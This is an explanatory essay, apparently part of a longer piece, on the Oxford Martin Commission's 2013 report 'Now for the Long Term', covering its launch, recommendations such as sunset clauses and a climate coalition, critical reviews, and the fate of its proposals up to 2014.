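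The main source on campaign groups and other outside contributors is Angus Hanton's report on the launch for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British group concerned with fairness between generations. Hanton wrote that the Commission had used input from many outside organisations. He named Peter Davies, Wales's Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, and the World Future Council, which had called at Rio+20 for a UN ombudsperson for future generations, but did not explain what either contributed or when. The Council's involvement is easier to corroborate, because its representative joined the discussion after Goldin's talk at the UN and Day's essay cites its brochure on ombudspersons. No other source found describes Davies's part.

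The Commission therefore followed the Pensions Commission's example only in part. No source found mentions an interim report from Lamy's group, so people outside the workshops seem to have had no published diagnosis to dispute before the recommendations came out. In August 2013, the United Nations published *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations*, the Secretary-General's report that the New York panel had helped to prepare. It argued that decisions about sharing burdens between present and future people should come from "open, reasoned processes". The Commission only gave advice and had no such decisions to make, but it was about to ask governments to make them.

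## The launch of "Now for the Long Term" and its reception, October 2013 onwards

The Commission presented *Now for the Long Term* at the Institution of Civil Engineers in London on the morning of 16 October 2013. Lamy and Goldin appeared with five other Commissioners: Nicholas Stern, Martin Rees, Mo Ibrahim, the consultant Roland Berger, and Julia Marton-Lefèvre, who directed the International Union for Conservation of Nature. According to the Oxford Martin School, the room was packed and others could watch by webcast.

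Lamy told the audience that this report, unlike others, had practical ideas for breaking gridlock. "What's missing is not the knowledge, it's the action," he said. *Think long term to address world's biggest problems*, a news report in The Conversation the next day, gives a longer version, in which Lamy described a chain from knowledge to awareness, then political energy, then action. The longer version is more convincing, because scientists can understand a danger that most voters and ministers have hardly noticed. It also fits the report better. Michael Marien's *Book Reviews*, a detailed review for the journal *Cadmus*, quotes the Commissioners as finding "remarkably limited comprehension or acknowledgement" of the scale and urgency of the problems. If they were right, some knowledge was missing, at least among the people who had to act.

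Somebody asked why the report would not be ignored, as so many others had been. According to Hanton, the Commissioners answered that its findings were topical and that people were fed up with the lack of progress on climate change. They also planned to publicise their ideas at events around the world. Lamy assured Hanton that this would not involve unnecessary travel, since most of them visited capital cities anyway. Hanton does not mention any government that had promised to adopt a recommendation.

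### The argument of the report

The report has 85 pages and 551 references. The Commissioners begin with seven "megatrends": growing and ageing populations, the move to cities and the rise of a middle class, inequality and unemployment, shifts of power between countries, insecure resources, a changing burden of disease, and the revolution in information technology.

In the second part, the Commissioners compare successes, such as the protection of the ozone layer and the campaign against tobacco, with failures, such as the shrinking of the Aral Sea and the Copenhagen climate talks of 2009. They conclude that five things make change difficult: institutions have not adapted to a closely connected world, politics and business run on short cycles, the public has lost trust in politics, problems can grow faster than anyone can solve them, and globalisation can amplify cultural differences. The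 Commissioners do not rank these obstacles in the executive summary, which the Catholic association ICMICA-MIIC reposted, so it is hard to tell how much they thought ending short-termism would achieve on its own.

The third part sets out five principles, under which the Commissioners make fifteen recommendations. The first four are coalitions of governments, companies and cities; more open and adaptable institutions; giving the future more weight; and investing in younger generations. The fifth, a "common platform of understanding", means a renewed dialogue on shared global values, and echoes Lamy's Oxford lecture of March 2012.

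### A climate coalition

The Commission's main answer to the deadlock over climate change was a proposed C20-C30-C40 coalition of the G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities. The cities already cooperated on climate policy through a network called the C40. Members of the coalition would work towards measurable targets on energy-efficient buildings and the faster spread of efficient vehicles, and would track emissions.

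The UN climate talks, like the Doha round, need a consensus, whereas a coalition needs only its own members' consent. Many cities control building rules and local transport, and a company can replace its vehicles without waiting for a treaty. If the members then cut emissions at a bearable cost, hesitant governments would have less reason to refuse. *Addressing the Global Governance Deficit*, a HuffPost article written on the Commission's behalf, argues that better results would also strengthen the legitimacy of international bodies, and that countries would gradually become more willing to delegate powers to them.

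The twenty countries are the proposal's weak point, because the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, whose disagreements were a large part of the deadlock. Others described the membership differently. In Engineering News' *Recommendations to foster greener environments* (2014), the Commissioner Trevor Manuel speaks of "20 systemically significant countries". In *Reading into the future this Christmas*, Camilla Toulmin (2013) understood the proposal as a group of governments that want to take the lead.

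A group of the largest emitters could do the most but would have to deal with disputes among its members, while a group of volunteers could start at once but would leave out the emissions of every country that stayed away. The Commission's nickname for the group, a "Coalition of the Working", suggests volunteers. Toulmin, who directed the International Institute for Environment and Development, thought the idea sensible but wanted large civil society organisations to join as well.

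### Sunset clauses

Lamy and Goldin wanted every publicly funded international institution to have a sunset clause, which would end it on a set date unless its members renewed it. At present, such bodies continue until their members agree to reform or close them. With a sunset clause, members who valued an institution would have to persuade the others to keep it, and countries with too little say could demand reform as a condition of renewal. The HuffPost article names China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia as countries that deserve better representation.

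At the launch, Ibrahim described the UN Security Council as "five silly guys, each waving a red card" and complained that India, Germany and Japan had no voice in it. But a sunset clause is least likely to help there, because each of the five permanent members can block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that set an end date for its own seat. Hanton reported that Lamy made a more modest suggestion, which was to give new UN bodies sunset clauses when they are created. Governments could agree to that more easily, but it would not change the Security Council. The Commissioners also wanted to "retire" some older bodies, but Hanton does not say which.

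Requiring consensus for renewal also lets a single government threaten to let a useful body lapse unless it gets its way, which is a more dangerous form of gridlock. But renewal can become a formality if it is easy. The UN's refugee agency started work in 1951 with a three-year mandate, and governments kept extending it until they dropped the time limit in 2003.

The clauses are also in tension with another recommendation, "Decades, not Days", which called for independent institutions that can work over long horizons. An institution that must regularly justify its existence has a reason to seek quick, visible results. Long intervals between renewals would reduce this problem but also weaken the threat of closure. Sunset clauses are promising as a remedy for gridlock mainly in new bodies, and they do little about short-termism.

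### The other recommendations

Four of the remaining thirteen would create new bodies or networks. CyberEx would warn governments and companies of threats to their computer systems. Fit Cities would bring city authorities together with food, drink and alcohol companies to fight non-communicable diseases. Worldstat would check the quality of global statistics, and a voluntary exchange on taxation and regulation would help countries deal with tax avoidance. A Long-Term Impact Index would track how well countries, companies and international institutions handle long-term issues.

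The Commissioners also wanted governments to move money from fossil-fuel and farm subsidies to the poor, offer poor families conditional cash transfers, and guarantee young people work or training. They asked for more open politics and for companies to look beyond quarterly results. Jakob von Uexkull of the World Future Council, responding to the report, thought fossil-fuel subsidies were the core of the climate problem and that governments could abolish them immediately.

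The recommendation on discounting addresses short-termism most directly. Economists usually give a cost less weight the further in the future it falls. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, damage of £1 million a century from now counts for about £7,600 today. At 1 per cent it counts for about £370,000. A flood barrier that looks like a waste of money at 5 per cent can easily be worth building at 1 per cent. The Commissioners wanted lower rates, and argued that people should not count for less simply because they are born later. A finance ministry could adopt a lower rate without negotiating with anybody, but it would still have to fund the projects that the lower rate justified.

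The fifteen proposals did not include a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations. Lamy said at the launch that such a post was a good idea as long as it made the issues more visible and meant less bureaucracy.

### Stewart Patrick's review

Stewart Patrick, who wrote on international institutions for an American think tank, reviewed the report three weeks after the launch in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013). He thought that reports by eminent people tend to be "short on imagination and substance" and called this one "a welcome exception". He already knew the seven trends from an American intelligence report. He found the analysis of obstacles fresher and liked the recommendations best, including the climate coalition and the sunset clauses. Marien was even more enthusiastic and called the report "a model of multi-disciplinary integration".

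Patrick complained of a lack of political realism. He noted that the Commission was asking elected leaders to put long-term, global interests ahead of what their constituents want now, and that it had not properly explained how to change political incentives so that leaders who did this would benefit. He asked how anyone could persuade the Indian parliament to abolish farm subsidies on which peasant communities depend.

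The Commissioners had part of an answer, since they wanted to redirect the money to the poor, which would give many peasants something in return. This would not help better-off farmers, who would lose, or the members of parliament who depend on their votes. The proposed index might embarrass a government that neglects the future, but only if its voters or lenders pay attention to such rankings. Independent institutions could take some decisions away from politicians, who would first have to agree to give them up. So the report has more on incentives than Patrick allowed, but most of it concerns businesses and institutions, and very little would help a minister win the next election. In December, Toulmin similarly concluded that the question of how to reward long-term choices remained largely unanswered. She also noted that the Commissioners said little about whether parliamentary committees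 for future generations had made any difference.

He also accused the Commission of silence on competing national interests, which he attributed to a belief that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to agreement. Lamy had said the opposite at the launch. The charge of silence is also not quite fair, since the Commissioners discussed shifts of power between countries, the overuse of shared resources, and resistance from tobacco, coal and oil companies, and urged the United States and China to work together. But the vested interests they named were corporate, and they wrote mostly about the mutual interests of states, citing the European single market and the ozone treaty as examples.

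Patrick had harder cases in mind. If India gains influence on the Security Council, the present members lose some, and every tonne of carbon one country is allowed to emit is a tonne others must cut to meet the same target. Neither the executive summary nor Marien's long account of the report contains a rule for dividing such burdens. This seems to be Patrick's most damaging criticism, because it concerns half of the Commission's mandate.

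Patrick pointed out that the word "sovereignty" never appears in the report. It is also missing from the executive summary and Marien's account. He thought this unfortunate, because governments often refuse to cooperate in order to keep their freedom of action. The recommendations respect that freedom, because the tax exchange is voluntary and no government would have to join the coalition. The Commissioners had in effect designed their proposals around sovereignty without discussing it, so they did not explain what to do when voluntary cooperation is not enough.

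Finally, Patrick charged that the Commission had ignored international leadership. Great powers have usually built the world's institutions, as the United States did in the 1940s, and he wanted to know who would do so now. The Commissioners listed leadership among the causes of past successes, but they meant individuals, such as Nelson Mandela and Gro Harlem Brundtland, who helped bring about the tobacco convention. Apart from the passage on the United States and China, they seem to have left his question open.

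Patrick also called the appeal for shared global values naïve, since governments disagree sincerely about censorship and about military intervention to protect civilians. The Commissioners knew about such differences and had named cultural bias as one of their five obstacles. They proposed more dialogue, and Patrick replied that this "will take some time".

### Younger members, and the question of a reply

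Hanton noted that the Commission had no members from younger generations and leaned towards the "great and the good". This is a fair criticism of a group that made investment in the young one of its five principles and worried about young people's disillusionment with politics. Younger members would not have represented the unborn, but they will live longer with the results of today's decisions. The sources found do not record a reply from the Commission.

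There is no known direct reply to Patrick either. The HuffPost article comes closest. It acknowledges that treaties and institutions depend on "the willingness of sovereign states", which can opt in or out, and blames the stalled trade and climate talks on a dispute over how much emerging economies owe. It says developed countries refuse to accept that development takes time, while developing countries won't accept that they must eventually follow the same rules. This describes well the conflict Patrick had found missing. The article shows no author or date, so it may be older than his review. Lamy probably contributed to it, because its four marks of good governance are the ones he had used in his Oxford lecture.

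### Attention in the first year

Lamy presented the report to Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, around the start of November 2013. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Pascal Lamy takes 'Now for the Long Term' to the United Nations* (2013), they discussed what it could add to the talks on post-2015 development goals. Launches in Berlin and Singapore followed. On 24 February 2014 Lamy spoke to 300 people in Geneva, where many of the institutions that would have to accept sunset clauses are based, and he emphasised those clauses in his talk. The next day he and Goldin met Herman Van Rompuy, President of the European Council, in Brussels. At a public event there, Goldin and other speakers discussed giving younger people's votes double weight, which was bolder than any of the report's fifteen recommendations. The Oxford Martin School's *Commission report launched at high-profile events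 in Geneva and Brussels* (2014) does not mention any commitment from Van Rompuy.

The Oxford Martin School counted more than 500,000 downloads of the report by the end of November 2013 and more than 850,000 by February 2014. *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014), which the School published on the first anniversary, gave totals of 34 events and well over one million online accesses. The School's ten-year history repeats the figure of 34 events, which suggests that the tour was over by the first anniversary. The history describes the million as "online views", but Chris Patten, in the same publication, calls them downloads. Accesses, views and downloads are different measures, and none of them shows how many people read the report.

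The anniversary statement describes the report as "endorsed by a range of world leaders" without naming them. The European Environment Agency listed it among its sources on global megatrends. All this shows that the report attracted attention, which is unusual for a document of its kind. There is much less evidence that it was adopted, meaning that a government or institution changed a rule, spent money or created a body because of it.

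### The four proposals that the School pursued

By October 2014 the School was concentrating on four of the fifteen recommendations: Worldstat, the climate coalition, the index and Fit Cities. The four did not include sunset clauses, which Lamy had promoted in Geneva eight months earlier. The School could advance all four by finding partners, but only governments can set an end date for an international institution.

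Worldstat got furthest. The economist Tony Atkinson organised a workshop in Oxford on 22 May 2014, where Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, led a discussion that included Joseph Stiglitz. The Oxford Martin School's *Expert meeting on the Oxford Martin Commission's Worldstat recommendation* (2014) reports that the participants agreed that the world needed a body to campaign for trustworthy statistics. A working group then drew up a plan, and *You say you want a data revolution*, by Eric Swanson and Shaida Badiee, described it in autumn 2015. Worldstat would expose political interference and the misuse of figures, but it would not regulate anybody, although the Commission had originally wanted it to. The group was looking for a host and for $2.7 million to $4 million to cover the first three years, and it meant to review its progress that October. No source found shows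 that it obtained a host or the money.

The coalition had influential supporters. In July 2014 Lamy chaired a meeting with Connie Hedegaard, the European Commissioner for Climate Action; a former Indian chief negotiator; and the heads of the C40 network of cities and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The Oxford Martin School's *Leaders on climate action meet to discuss proposed new coalition* (2014) gives the aim as building momentum for the Paris climate summit of December 2015. By October 2014 the two networks were discussing a study of what the coalition might do, and the School had begun to approach possible member countries, which the coalition still lacked. The last record found of the project dates from that month. Governments reached an agreement in Paris through the UN negotiations that the coalition was supposed to work around, and no source found credits the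 coalition with any part in it.

The index depended on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that publishes many international comparisons. After a meeting with its Secretary-General, Ángel Gurría, the School and the OECD started to work out what the index should cover and how to calculate it. No record of the index found so far dates from after October 2014, so it is unclear whether they dropped the idea or continued it under another name.

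Trevor Manuel promoted Fit Cities, together with the coalition, at a summit of mayors in Johannesburg in February 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Advancing creative coalitions at the C40 Cities Mayors Summit* (2014). Peter Piot then led talks with Boris Johnson, the Mayor of London, about hosting a meeting of mayors. Staff from the School and from Piot's institution, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, were still meeting Johnson's health officials in October 2014, when the record ends.

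A network much like Fit Cities now exists, called the Partnership for Healthy Cities. It dates from 2017, according to The Daily Star's *Mayors from around the world met for inaugural partnership for healthy cities* (2023), and held its first summit in March 2023, co-hosted by a later Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the World Health Organization and the health organisation Vital Strategies back the partnership, whereas the Commission had wanted food, drink and alcohol companies to take part. Vital Strategies' *60 cities meet to transform local ideas into public health action* puts its size at 74 cities, all working to prevent non-communicable diseases and injuries. No source found connects the partnership with Piot's talks or the Commission.
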